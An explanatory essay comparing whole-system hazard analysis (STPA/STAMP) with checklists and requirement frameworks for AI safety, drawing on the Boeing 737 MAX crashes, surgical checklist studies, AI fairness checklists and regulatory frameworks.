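# Whole-system safety analysis and checklists for deployed AI systems

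## What an AI system includes and how its safety is judged

Organisations that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) try to keep it safe in two main ways. One is to analyse the whole system in which the AI works, including the people, and look for ways it could cause harm. The other is to work through a checklist of measures that should be in place. Whole-system analysis comes from system safety, an engineering discipline that treats safety as a property of a complete system, including its people and organisations. The checklists come from standards, laws and company policies. Many organisations do some of both, and specialists disagree about which should guide the other.

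### The parts of an AI system

Any AI product is built around a model, the trained program that takes in text or images and produces an output. A model does very little on its own. For example, an imaginary mail-order pharmacy has an AI agent on its website. An agent is a model that can act through other programs as well as reply. A customer writes that her blood-pressure tablets have run out. A filter, a separate program that screens messages, lets hers through. Other software combines her message with the pharmacy's written instructions on what the agent may discuss and when it must hand over to a person. The model then produces a request to a tool, here a program that opens the customer's record and places an order. A pharmacist in the warehouse checks the order against the prescription on file and releases the parcel.

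The pharmacist and the staff who watch the chat are the operators, and the customer is the user. The pharmacy company is the deployer, the organisation that puts the AI system to use, and it decides how many orders a pharmacist must clear in an hour. The model developer, which trained the model, may be another firm with no knowledge of this pharmacy. A regulator licenses the pharmacy and can inspect it. "AI system" here means the model together with its tools, software, operators, users and governing organisation, as deployed for one use, so the same model behind a bank's website belongs to a different AI system.

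In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) say that complex systems can fail because engineers draw the system's boundary too narrowly. They consider only the equipment, or in AI only the algorithm, and leave out the people and organisations that deliver the service. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the US aviation regulator certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers but never software by itself, because the harm software can do depends on the aircraft it is part of. They also note that most guidance on human factors assumes a trained operator, whereas anyone can open the pharmacy's website and use it without training.

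Leveson and Thomas (2018), in their handbook on the hazard analysis method STPA, define a loss as an outcome that stakeholders find unacceptable. For the pharmacy, losses include an injury to a patient or a stranger learning which medicines a customer takes. A hazard is a system state that leads to a loss under worst-case environmental conditions. One hazard for the pharmacy is that a parcel leaves the warehouse with a medicine or dose that differs from the patient's current prescription. Many such parcels would do no harm, because the patient would notice the odd label and telephone. The definition uses the worst case because the pharmacy controls what it sends but has little control over who opens the box. Leveson and Thomas make the same point with a nuclear plant, whose engineers can prevent a release of radioactive material but cannot control the wind.

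A safety constraint is a condition the system must meet to stay out of the hazardous state. The simplest way to write one is to state the opposite of the hazard. If the hazard is a parcel that doesn't match the current prescription, the constraint is that every parcel must match it. A further constraint is that if a wrong parcel does leave, staff must find out and reach the patient in time. Neither constraint mentions the model, because a model misreading a drug's name is only one possible cause of a wrong parcel. An analyst who wrote that cause into the hazard could easily overlook the others.

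### Reliability and safety

Reliability is the probability that a part does what its specification requires, over time and under given conditions, while safety concerns whether the whole system avoids losses. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used a valve to explain the difference in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004). An engineer can measure a valve's reliability on a test bench, she wrote, but a statement about its safety has no meaning unless it specifies which plant the valve is in.

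A system can cause harm even when every part works as specified. Suppose a pharmacy's refill tool is specified to repeat the last order. On Monday a doctor halves a patient's dose, and the new prescription waits in a queue for staff to type in. On Tuesday the patient asks for a refill and the tool repeats the old dose, as it has done correctly ten thousand times. The pharmacist checks the order against the prescription on file, which is still the old one, and finds that they match. The pharmacy then posts the wrong dose. More testing of the tool against its specification would not reveal the problem, because the tool did what was specified.

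An unreliable part can be harmless. If the program that looks up delivery dates fails one time in ten, customers get an apology and a telephone number. A model that misreads one drug name in fifty may cause no wrong parcels if the pharmacist catches every error. But safety then depends on the pharmacist having enough time to check, and a manager who halves that time makes the AI system more dangerous without changing the model.

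Real cases of the first kind are easy to find. Leveson and Thomas describe a rental company in Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. When the cars were carried on ferries, the devices worked as designed and disabled them. The ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived to clear the decks.

### From broken parts to inadequate control

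Leveson (2026) writes in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* that most safety engineering tools are 50 to 70 years old and are based on the assumption that accidents begin when a component fails. Two standard tools are failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) and fault tree analysis. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, briefly defines both in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). In FMEA, the analyst works from the bottom up, taking each part in turn, listing the ways it can fail and tracing the effects. In fault tree analysis, the analyst works from the top down, starting with an unwanted event, such as a ruptured tank, and identifying what could cause it. The analyst then does the same for each cause until the branches end in events such as a corroded wall or a stuck valve.

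Analysts can also use a fault tree to calculate probabilities. When an event requires two failures, they multiply the two probabilities, so two independent failures that each have a one in a thousand chance give a combined chance of one in a million. This calculation is valid only if the failures are independent. Leveson and Thomas give the example of an aircraft battery whose manufacturer had calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours. In 2013, two of these batteries malfunctioned within two weeks. The aircraft had a system to clear the smoke, but the battery malfunction also shut down the unit that powered it.

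Leveson and Thomas accept that these methods worked well enough for the electromechanical machines of their day. They suit software badly, because software does not wear out. It follows its instructions, and problems arise when those instructions are wrong for the circumstances. Leveson's 2004 paper describes an accident at a chemical reactor in England, where a computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and of cooling water into a condenser. The programmers had been told that, for any fault, the computer should leave every control where it was and sound an alarm. It did this when a sensor reported low oil in a gearbox. By coincidence, catalyst had just entered the reactor and the computer had only begun to increase the flow of cooling water, so the flow stayed low. The reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the atmosphere.

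An FMEA of that plant would have had little to examine, because the gearbox signal was a minor matter and the software met its requirements. NASA's Mars Polar Lander was lost in a similar way. Its leg sensors gave false signals when the legs unfolded, which was normal for the sensors but missing from the software requirements. The software treated the signals as a touchdown and cut the engines about 40 metres above the ground. Leveson complained that fault trees of the period often covered such possibilities with a box marked "Software Fails", which doesn't identify anything an engineer could fix.

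The 2004 paper introduced her alternative, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), in which an accident happens because a system's controls did not enforce its safety constraints. Controllers include a computer that opens a valve, a manager who sets shift lengths, and a government that writes regulations. Each controller works in a loop, acting on a process and receiving feedback. It relies on what Leveson calls a process model, which is a set of beliefs about the current state of things in a person and may be a few stored values in software. Losses occur when the process model is out of date, when feedback is missing, or when the rule for acting does not suit the situation. The rule was at fault at the English reactor, because freezing every control is sensible in a steady plant but dangerous in one that has just taken on catalyst. At the imaginary pharmacy, the process model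 is out of date because the stored prescription is a day behind the doctor's.

This account still includes component failures, as one more thing that the controls must handle. Leveson's 2026 paper presents the approach as an extension of the older assumptions. STAMP is a model of why accidents happen, and in 2004 she offered it as a hypothesis that systems theory is a useful way to analyse them. She and her colleagues later built on it to create STPA, a method for looking for possible accidents in advance.

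### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX show how a conventional safety assessment can miss this kind of flaw. The plane had larger engines than its predecessor, and they tended to push its nose up at steep angles. Boeing added a software function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal stabilizer on the tail to bring the nose down. MCAS activated when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted and a sensor showed a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The plane had two of these sensors, but a high reading from one was enough to activate MCAS.

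The US Federal Aviation Administration (2020) reviewed the aircraft's return to service and found that this design let a false reading from one sensor activate MCAS. When a pilot countered with the electric trim switch and then released it, MCAS waited five seconds and pushed the nose down again. Each push moved the stabilizer by a fixed amount regardless of its current position, so the pushes added up until the crew could no longer hold the nose up with the control column alone.

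On 29 October 2018, the left sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the right. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each push until the last few, which they did not fully correct. All 189 people on board died. On 10 March 2019, the left sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 jumped to 74.5 degrees, about 59 degrees above the right, and 157 people died.

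Boeing's engineers rated the hazard of MCAS activating when it should not as "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". On their scale, "major" meant a remote event that might reduce control or add to the crew's workload. To test the rating, they put pilots in a simulator and moved the stabilizer as MCAS would. The NTSB found that they did not simulate the false sensor reading that caused this movement on the accident flights. The simulator pilots therefore did not have to deal with the other effects of that reading, which were a control column shaking to warn of a stall and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Boeing had assumed, in line with FAA guidance, that pilots would recognise the stabilizer movement and correct it immediately. In March 2016 it extended MCAS to improve the aircraft's behaviour near a stall at low speed, had pilots repeat the simulator assessment,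 and left the rating unchanged.

The 737 MAX case does not fit perfectly with accidents in which every part met its specification. The Lion Air sensor was faulty because a repair shop had mis-calibrated it and nobody noticed. Staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure also maintain, in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), that MCAS did not meet its own design requirements. But bad sensors are common in aviation. This one became fatal because the design let a single sensor command the tail repeatedly, and because the hazard assessment did not trace the sensor's fault through to everything the crew would see and feel. Bloomfield and Rushby attribute the crashes to the validation of safety requirements, and claim that all failures of modern aircraft originate there and none in the checking of software against its specification. That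 claim is sweeping, but the MAX crashes support it, and so do Boeing's repairs. The new software compares both sensors, allows one push for each episode of high angle of attack, and stops while the crew still has enough control.

### Checklists, requirement frameworks and the question of priority

A checklist is a fixed list of items to confirm or actions to take, each of which someone can mark as done. The MAX had one for a runaway stabilizer. The crew holds the control column firmly, disengages the autopilot and autothrottle, sets two switches to "cutout" and trims the aircraft by hand. On the flight before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft had the same sensor fault. A different crew noticed the nose-down trim, and the captain used those switches. The crew reported completing this checklist and two others, then continued the flight and landed. The difficulty was knowing which checklist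 to use. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered a revised version of the procedure as an interim measure. Four months later, the Ethiopian crew discussed the same switches and apparently moved them to cutout, but by then the aircraft was badly out of trim.

A requirement framework is a standard, law or company policy that lists what must be in place. It may not specify how to meet the requirements, and its writers may reject the word "checklist". US and European airworthiness rules are one example. Boeing's safety analysis of the MAX stabilizer, which the FAA (2022) released in redacted form, opens with a long table that lists these rules individually. Some can be checked with a measuring gauge, such as the rule that no cable in certain flight controls may be thinner than an eighth of an inch. Others require analysis, such as the rule that any failure that would prevent continued safe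 flight must be extremely improbable. After the table, Boeing presented a hazard assessment, an FMEA and a fault tree, and concluded that the system complied.

The MAX had both the list and the analysis, so both sides of the argument can cite it. The House committee staff took the crashes of a "compliant airplane" as proof that the regulatory system was fundamentally flawed. Reuters reported in October 2019 that an international panel of regulators had found that MCAS "was not evaluated as a complete and integrated function" in the certification papers. That finding supports those who want analysis of the whole system. But a rule in Boeing's own table required the analysis to consider the warnings a crew would receive, so a defender of requirement lists can fairly answer that the list included the right item and the work done under it fell short.

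Almost nobody proposes using only one approach. The airworthiness rules require analysis, and analysts produce constraints that someone must then confirm. People disagree about which approach should take priority. Suppose the pharmacy has one safety engineer and six weeks before its agent goes live. She could work through a published list of controls for AI and use the remaining time to analyse whatever seems doubtful. Or she could start with the possibility of a wrong parcel leaving the warehouse, trace every way that could happen, and use the findings to decide which controls the pharmacy needs. Starting from the parcel gives her a fair chance of finding the queue of untyped prescriptions, which she would find from the list only if somebody had thought to include it. However, working from the list makes her less likely to forget the ordinary protections that everyone already knows are necessary.

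## The case for checklists and requirement frameworks

If the pharmacy's safety engineer decides to start from a published list, she has to choose among very different documents that people call checklists. Some fit on a page and take a few minutes to complete, while others are laws. Critics often treat them all as one thing, and apply a fair objection to a page of yes-or-no questions to a regulation that requires a thorough study of risks.

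### Four kinds of list

A task checklist covers the steps of one job, and workers go through it as they go. The best-known example is the World Health Organization (WHO) checklist for surgery. Haynes, Weiser and colleagues tested it in eight hospitals (*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, 2009). It has 19 items, and the surgical team confirms them aloud at three points: before the anaesthetic, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. One item reads "The surgical site is marked or site marking is not applicable". A nurse can check this by looking at the patient, and a second nurse would give the same answer.

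Responsible-AI questionnaires for teams that build AI products cover subjects such as fairness and privacy. Most consist of yes-or-no questions, according to Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020), in *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*. They quote one question that begins "Do you currently have a process to classify and assess potential risks". A team with a poor process can truthfully answer yes and so meet this item.

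Management standards and laws apply to whole organisations. In 2023 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework*. One entry calls for the means, and a responsible person, to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate AI systems" that do not perform as intended. At the pharmacy, a named member of staff would be able to switch the agent off on a Sunday night. NIST does not certify organisations, so the pharmacy would judge for itself whether it had done enough. NIST also writes in the framework that its actions "do not constitute a checklist".

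The international standard ISO/IEC 42001, also from 2023, relies on outside auditors. A company that wants the certificate must assess the risks of its AI, compare its measures with the controls listed in an annex, and give reasons for any control it leaves out. The auditor examines how the company manages its AI and does not certify that any one product is safe.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets detailed duties for "high-risk" uses, such as sorting job applications. A high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events", which an engineer can check quickly. The Act also requires the supplier to identify and analyse the system's known and reasonably foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, and to keep that analysis up to date. For most high-risk uses the supplier assesses its own compliance, and regulators can fine it for breaches. The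 EU postponed these duties in 2026, before they began to apply. A separate, voluntary EU code of practice covers general-purpose AI models. Developers that sign it can use it to show that they meet the Act's rules for such models. Signatories that develop the most capable models also commit to writing a safety framework and analysing severe risks, such as help with cyberattacks.

A frontier safety framework is a policy, published by an AI company, that ties safeguards to what its most advanced models can do. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, sets a "High" level for hacking. A model reaches this level if, for instance, it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". OpenAI must then have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before it releases the model. OpenAI runs or commissions the tests, and its leadership decides whether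 the safeguards are sufficient.

Only the surgical checklist and the yes-or-no questionnaires are checklists in the strict sense. NIST, the ISO standard, the EU and OpenAI all call for some analysis of risk but mostly leave the method open. The AI Act, for example, doesn't require a fault tree or STPA, and a company might try to satisfy it with one meeting and a spreadsheet, though a regulator could object. A supporter of whole-system analysis can therefore accept most of these documents and still complain that they don't ensure the analysis is good.

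### What a list can do

The main argument for lists is that people leave out things they already know they should do. Before introducing the WHO checklist, Haynes and colleagues measured how often surgical teams carried out six basic steps, such as counting the sponges and confirming the patient's identity aloud. The teams completed all six for only 34.2% of patients. They gave preventive antibiotics within an hour before the incision to 56% of the patients who should have had them. Surgeons already knew, without a hazard analysis, that late antibiotics lead to infections. With the checklist, 83% of such patients got their antibiotics on time.

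The antibiotics item also led three hospitals to reorganise the work. Staff had often given the drugs on the ward, where delays were frequent, and these hospitals moved the task into the operating room. So a list can sometimes expose a flaw in the wider system, even though it wasn't designed to. The pharmacy might similarly launch its agent without saving the conversations, or without deciding who may switch it off, and a list would remind the engineer of both on her first morning.

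Checklists also pass on lessons from earlier accidents. Turley, Elam and Brindle interviewed 51 surgical staff and administrators in five high-income countries for *International Perspectives on Modifications to the Surgical Safety Checklist* (2023). A surgeon in Canada told them that two or three wrong-side operations in a row would bring an urgent review of the checklist. An anaesthetist in the UK said teams added items after an incident. A new nurse at such a hospital benefits from earlier mistakes without having to imagine them herself.

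A checklist can take little time and few new resources to introduce. In the WHO trial, all eight hospitals introduced the checklist within a month, and some took only a week. Haynes and colleagues say that only two items required significant resources, antibiotics and pulse oximeters (which measure blood oxygen), and every hospital already had both.

Checklist users also do not need rare expertise. White, Baxter and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation of a countrywide implementation*, describe a three-day course that introduced the surgical checklist at 21 hospitals in Madagascar. The 427 people who took it adapted the list to their own hospital, practised in simulations and learned to count instruments. None of the hospitals had enough pulse oximeters for routine use, so the trainers donated some. Three to four months later, 65% of the 183 staff who answered a questionnaire said they always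 used the checklist in full. This result was self-reported, and the researchers did not measure deaths or complications. Still, a small travelling team spread the practice across most of a poor country in seven months. The same team probably could not have taught every hospital to carry out a good STPA in a three-day course.

A fixed list also lets outsiders compare organizations. Ontario, for example, publishes the percentage of operations in which each hospital uses the surgical checklist. Hazard analyses are much harder to compare, because each analyst may divide the system differently and use different words for the same danger. Fixed requirements are also easier to enforce. A regulator can fine a company for keeping no logs, but it would struggle to prove that an analyst should have thought of a particular hazard.

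Within a company, a list can protect people who raise concerns. One practitioner in the study by Madaio and colleagues said that without a set time for raising fairness problems, the only way to raise them was to become an "annoying squeaky wheel". Another said that when a team runs short of time, "the first things to go are the ones that aren't official processes". A participant recalled that teams had once shipped products despite accessibility problems, but with a formal list, a single person could ask for a review, and teams now held a product back until they had fixed the problems. A hazard analysis could in principle give people the same standing, but only if the company made it an official step, which would put it on a list.

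### Evidence from surgery

Surgery offers the best evidence on whether checklists improve outcomes, because many hospitals adopted nearly the same list and deaths are easy to count. The WHO trial ran from October 2007 to September 2008 in Toronto, New Delhi, Amman, Auckland, Manila, London, Seattle and Ifakara, Tanzania. Haynes and colleagues compared 3,733 patients treated before the checklist was introduced with 3,955 treated afterwards. Deaths in hospital fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with any major complication, including death, fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. Some later accounts misquote these figures; White and colleagues, for instance, give the complication rates as 17% and 11%.

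Results at individual hospitals suggest that the checklist worked in more than one way. At one lower-income hospital, the share of patients given antibiotics at the right time rose from 29.8% to 96.2% with the checklist, and infections of the surgical wound fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. That single item could account for most of the improvement. At a hospital in a high-income country, complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%, even though staff carried out all six measured steps for 94.2% of patients, compared with 94.1% before. The checklist's introductions and briefings may have helped, since none of the eight hospitals had held formal team briefings before, or the cause may have been unrelated to the checklist.

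A before-and-after study cannot settle that question, because anything else that changed between the two periods could explain the difference in patients' outcomes. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* (Qaiser, Noman and colleagues, 2024) summarises a later study of Auckland's main hospital, where patients' outcomes improved from 2004 to 2013. That period began years before the hospital introduced the checklist and ended years after. A short study spanning the introduction could have credited the checklist with part of a longer trend.

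People may also work more carefully when they know that someone is studying them, which researchers call the Hawthorne effect. Haynes and colleagues tried to deal with both problems. They kept the study under a year to limit the effect of slow trends, and they found that having an observer in the operating room didn't change the result. But only 37.5% of patients had a data collector watching, and the surgical teams, who also knew about the project, supplied the information for the rest.

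Ontario then tried the checklist on a much larger scale. The province's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly on their use of it from July 2010. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) used health records from 101 hospitals, more than a third of which had started using the checklist in April 2010, to compare 109,341 operations before the checklist with 106,370 afterwards. The adjusted risk of death within 30 days, or later during the same hospital stay, went from 0.71% to 0.65%, and complications went from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant, and no single hospital had a significant change in its death rate.

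The Ontario result rules out a near-halving of deaths like the one in the WHO trial, but it leaves room for a smaller benefit. The 95% confidence interval for the odds of death runs from a fall of 20% to a rise of 3%. The WHO trial's own result was weaker in high-income countries, where deaths at its four hospitals fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, which was not statistically significant. About 61% of the Ontario operations were day cases, compared with about 10% in the WHO trial, so many of the Ontario patients had little risk to reduce. However, Urbach and colleagues also found no significant fall in deaths among emergency patients or among people who stayed in hospital.

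A second explanation is that many Ontario teams did not really use the checklist. Hospitals reported using it in at least 98% of operations after June 2010, but Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health doubted this in an editorial, which The Hospitalist covered in *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. The ministry did not require formal team training, although 97 of the 101 hospitals said they had run some kind of special programme. The WHO hospitals had much closer support. Each had a local project leader, a full-time data collector, backing from its administration and a visit from the lead researchers, who first told the local leader where the hospital was falling short.

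Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where staff completed the whole checklist in only 39% of operations after it became mandatory. Deaths fell among patients whose checklist was complete, but not among those whose checklist was partly or wholly blank. They warn that selection probably explains much of this difference, so it doesn't prove that completing the checklist saves lives. A team rushing to save a dying patient is more likely to skip the form, and that patient is more likely to die whether or not the form is completed.

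Places that put more sustained effort into the checklist have reported better results. Turley and colleagues contrast Ontario with South Carolina, where they say a statewide initiative cut deaths by 22%. The original study compared 14 hospitals that completed a voluntary programme with the state's other hospitals. Death rates in the two groups had followed similar trends beforehand, which makes the comparison stronger than a simple before-and-after one. But hospitals determined enough to join the programme and finish it might have improved without a checklist.

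Ramsay and colleagues (2019) studied hospital admissions across Scotland from 2000 to 2014. The death rate among surgical patients fell from 0.76% to 0.46%, with the fastest decline in the years when hospitals were introducing the checklist. The rate did not fall similarly among patients who did not have surgery, so a general improvement in hospital care probably does not explain the decline. However, Scotland also launched a national patient safety programme in this period, and its other surgical measures may have contributed.

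Qaiser and colleagues reviewed 13 studies of the WHO checklist and report that 12 found lower mortality. That count overstates the strength of the evidence, because it must include Ontario's statistically insignificant change as a decrease. Randomised evidence would be more convincing, but in 2014 Urbach and colleagues could not point to a randomised trial that had shown a benefit. In 2015 Haugen and colleagues published a trial that introduced the checklist to surgical specialties at two Norwegian hospitals in random order. Complications fell substantially, but the overall drop in deaths was not statistically significant.

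Together, these studies make it likely that the surgical checklist helps when teams learn to use it and then do so. How much it helps is uncertain, and Ontario's results suggest that requiring hospitals to use it and report how often they do may achieve little. Differences in implementation plausibly explain why results varied between places, but this remains an inference because none of the studies randomly assigned hospitals to good or poor training.

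Surgery is also well suited to checklists. The main dangers are familiar, the same operation happens thousands of times, and researchers had tested several of the items beforehand. Earlier studies had found that well-timed antibiotics alone cut wound infections by 33% to 88%. People writing checklists for AI agents usually have no such figures. The surgical results therefore support lists of ordinary precautions much more than lists meant to anticipate how a new kind of system will fail.

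### Fairness checklists for AI teams

Two studies led by Microsoft researchers examined what happens when AI teams use a list. For the 2020 study, Madaio and colleagues worked with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies. The practitioners, who included product managers, data scientists and designers, were building 37 products or services in fields such as healthcare, finance and advertising. The researchers interviewed 14 people, drafted a fairness checklist and revised it over two rounds of workshops. Participants put notes on items they wanted to change and coloured dots on those they thought would be easy or hard.

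The practitioners described a haphazard starting point, where an engineer might happen to notice a problem and discuss it with a colleague who sat nearby. Most welcomed a checklist, and many worried that they were missing something and did not know what questions to ask. They wanted the list to fit the stages of their existing work, come with examples and guidance, and have support from senior managers. The final version covers a product from the first idea to its use by customers. One early item is "Scrutinize system vision for potential fairness-related harms to stakeholder groups", with a list of types of harm to consider.

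Two kinds of item were especially hard to fit in: consulting people the product might affect, and checking fairness after launch. Teams lacked the money and methods for consultation. After launch, they already tracked speed, revenue and user numbers, but not fairness, even when they had tested for it beforehand. The researchers kept both kinds of item on the checklist.

The second study, *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize* (Madaio, Chen and colleagues, 2024), asked 13 practitioners from seven organisations to adapt this general checklist to their own work. Someone working on a healthcare model said a team would have to add healthcare concerns, such as the US rules on patients' records. Others wanted to skip stages that did not apply to them, or to regroup the items by theme. Some items gave no guidance on what to do. For example, under one item, teams consider who will gain or lose power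 because of the system. One participant admired this question but expected colleagues to reply, "Well, what do I do about that?"

The participants generally expected product or project managers to adapt the list, with help from data scientists. Several did not know who should then decide whether an item was complete, or who could stop a product if the answers were bad. One wanted a trained adviser to read each completed list and point out what the team had failed to consider. Some participants found adapting the list useful in itself, because people who had argued about the items at the start of a project had a shared vocabulary when a problem came up later.

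Surgical teams adapt their lists in a similar way. Turley and colleagues spoke to an anaesthetist in New Zealand whose team had moved the question about expected blood loss to the pause just before the incision, when the surgeon was more likely to take part. A colleague in the UK had moved it to a meeting before each case, because blood can take an hour to prepare and asking once the patient was unconscious was too late. Both changes were sensible and required someone to think about who knows what at which moment. STPA asks analysts to consider the same thing more systematically. So a general list works best when someone who understands the local system has already done some analysis.

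Neither fairness study tested whether the checklist made any product fairer. The first describes what practitioners wanted. In the second, only three of the 13 participants had used this checklist before, so much of what the others said was about how they would adapt it. People who volunteer for research on fairness probably care about it more than their colleagues do. The EU's duties for high-risk systems could eventually provide evidence on a far larger scale, but they have been postponed, so there are no enforcement results to study yet.

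### Box-ticking

The usual objection to checklists is that people mark items as done to satisfy an auditor or a manager, and everyone then believes that the system is safe. Madaio and colleagues heard this from several participants. One recalled that software teams had wrongly treated security checklists as proof of security. Another expected that any item with a numerical target would be easy to "game" without making anything fairer. In the 2024 study, a data science manager who used an ethics checklist feared that people would complete it as "busywork" if a compliance officer imposed it on every project. Ontario may be a large-scale example, since reported checklist use was nearly perfect but deaths did not clearly fall.

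Aviation has a version of the same problem, even though pilots have used checklists for decades. Researchers studied the cockpit after several airline crashes in the 1980s in which crews had misused checklists. According to a summary by Madaio and colleagues, they found that pilots missed critical actions because they skipped items or combined several when they thought another check already covered them. They also found that aircraft manufacturers had often written the lists and airlines had seldom adapted them to their own procedures.

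Defenders of checklists reasonably reply that analysis can be a formality too. Boeing's analyses did not prevent the 737 MAX crashes. A company under pressure to release a product can commission a shallow analysis as easily as it can tick a box, and outsiders may find the shallow analysis harder to spot because it runs to hundreds of pages. If managers reward people for appearing to have done the work, switching from checklists to analysis will not fix the problem.

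The other reply is to write better items and check how people use them. Aviation researchers recommended that one pilot read each item aloud and the other confirm it, so that nobody could complete the list alone and in silence. Turley and colleagues describe a US hospital that replaced the boxes on its surgical checklist with bullet points to show that the items were mandatory. The fairness checklist has no scores or thresholds. Madaio and colleagues meant it to start a discussion within teams, and they compare it with structural engineering checklists, which ensure that the right people have met to discuss risks that nobody could have listed in advance.

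That solution makes it harder to check whether people have followed the list. A nurse can see whether a surgeon has marked the right knee, but an inspector cannot easily tell whether a team has seriously scrutinised its plans. Someone with experience has to read what the team wrote and judge it, like the adviser one participant in the 2024 study wanted but did not have. The more thought an item requires, the less it allows the easy, comparable checks that made lists attractive. This gives the pharmacy's engineer a reason to use short, strict items for the precautions she already understands, such as saving the logs and naming the person who can switch off the agent. An item like "consider how the agent could harm a patient" would give her little help, because answering it properly is most of the work she needs help with.

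## The case for analysing the whole system

The pharmacy's engineer cannot work out how the agent might harm a patient by studying the agent alone. Much of the answer lies in the prescription queue, the warehouse and the patient's home. People who want safety work to begin with the whole system make this into a general argument:

- Harm happens to people and things in a system's environment, so nobody can find it by looking only at a part.
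- It often comes from interactions between parts that each work as specified.
- A list with one item per part does not examine interactions.
- Safety analysis should therefore start from the whole system and what it could do to its surroundings.

### Counting the interactions

Suppose the pharmacy counts ten parts in its AI system: the model, the message filter, the written instructions, the ordering tool, the customer records, the queue of new prescriptions, the staff who type them in, the pharmacist, the manager who sets the pharmacist's targets, and the customer. A list with one item per part has ten items. But each part can interact with the nine others, and counting each pair once gives 10 × 9 ÷ 2 = 45 pairs. With twenty parts, the list has twenty items and there are 190 pairs.

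Failures can involve more than two parts. The refill repeated an old dose because of how the queue, the tool and the pharmacist's check combined. Ten parts form 120 groups of three, and 1,013 groups of two or more. If each part can be in one of three conditions, such as working, slow or out of date, the system has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations of conditions, not counting the order of events. No team can examine all of these, whatever method it uses.

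Whole-system analysts avoid checking every combination by working backwards. They start from a parcel that doesn't match the current prescription and look only for combinations that could produce it, which soon leads them to the parts that hold or change information about the dose. They skip most of the 1,013 groups this way, and sometimes they will skip one that matters. If nobody has listed "a patient goes without medicine" as a loss, they may never examine the filter that blocks an urgent message.

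Nuclear engineers also reduce the number of events they must study by choosing the worst ones, such as the largest credible tsunami, and designing the plant to withstand them. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend considering this approach for AI. The pharmacy could assume that a new prescription waits in the queue for a four-day holiday weekend. If its checks still catch the old dose after four days, they should also catch it after one. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that for AI it may be hard to find a set of worst cases that covers enough, because events can vary in so many ways.

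The argument's conclusion is a little stronger than its premises support. The premises show that a list of parts is not enough, but an engineer could still start with the parts and add items for the interactions that matter. She would need a way to pick those interactions out of hundreds. One way is to use past accidents, which have led surgical teams to add items to their checklists. A new kind of system has no accident record, so the most obvious alternative is to work back from the losses.

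### Leveson's lessons applied to AI

In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology applied seven lessons from one of Leveson's books to AI. Two are about the difference between reliability and safety. Another is that chains of events explain accidents poorly, because they lead investigators to a broken part or a careless operator. The remaining four are that probabilities may not be the best way to express risk, that operators' errors come from the conditions in which they work, that systems tend to drift towards higher risk, and that blame stops people from learning what went wrong.

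Dobbe's example for reliability is software that predicts where crime will happen. Developers can adjust the model until its outputs pass a test for bias. But if police already patrol some neighbourhoods too heavily, they will keep making more arrests there, and those arrests become training data for the next model. A test of the model alone would miss this loop. An analyst can find it by also examining where the data comes from and how police use the predictions.

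Dobbe also discusses a 2016 crash in Florida that killed the driver of a Tesla on Autopilot when a lorry crossed the road ahead. The car's designers had not built it to identify a crossing lorry. He says Tesla could prevent a repeat by improving the vision system until it detects such predictable obstacles, or by restricting the system to situations where its errors cannot create a hazard. Somebody who thinks only about the vision system will probably overlook the second option.

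In 2018 a self-driving test car belonging to Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The test driver had been looking at her phone, and the NTSB named her role as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and a lack of measures against the complacency that automation encourages. Despite these failings, the car would have met a checklist item such as "a test driver is present to take over".

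Dobbe treats the AI as a controller in Leveson's sense, and adds that its goal must include the safety constraints. He applies this idea to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud with the help of a risk-scoring system. In his account, the system influenced decisions on the basis of illegitimate inputs, had no safeguards, and took no account of what a false accusation does to a family. A more accurate score would have meant fewer false accusations, but families still wrongly accused would have needed a proper way to dispute the verdict, which no change to the score could provide.

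All these cases are explanations after the event, and a framework that explains accidents well might not have predicted them. Dobbe calls it naive to think his strategies are easy to apply, because AI is so flexible that engineers will struggle to describe what it controls and how. He also warns that system safety methods create or reinforce power relationships, and the people who define the system have a large say in whose losses the analysis counts.

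### A dispute over definitions

Three years later, Dobbe (2025) made a sharper version of the argument in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, which objected to the definitions in the first full *International AI Safety Report*. In that report, published in January 2025, 96 experts surveyed the risks of general-purpose AI and ways to reduce them. The experts defined a "system" as one or more models combined with components such as a user interface or content filters, which leaves out the user. They defined safety largely as the avoidance of harmful outputs. Dobbe argued that they had mistaken the reliability of a model for safety.

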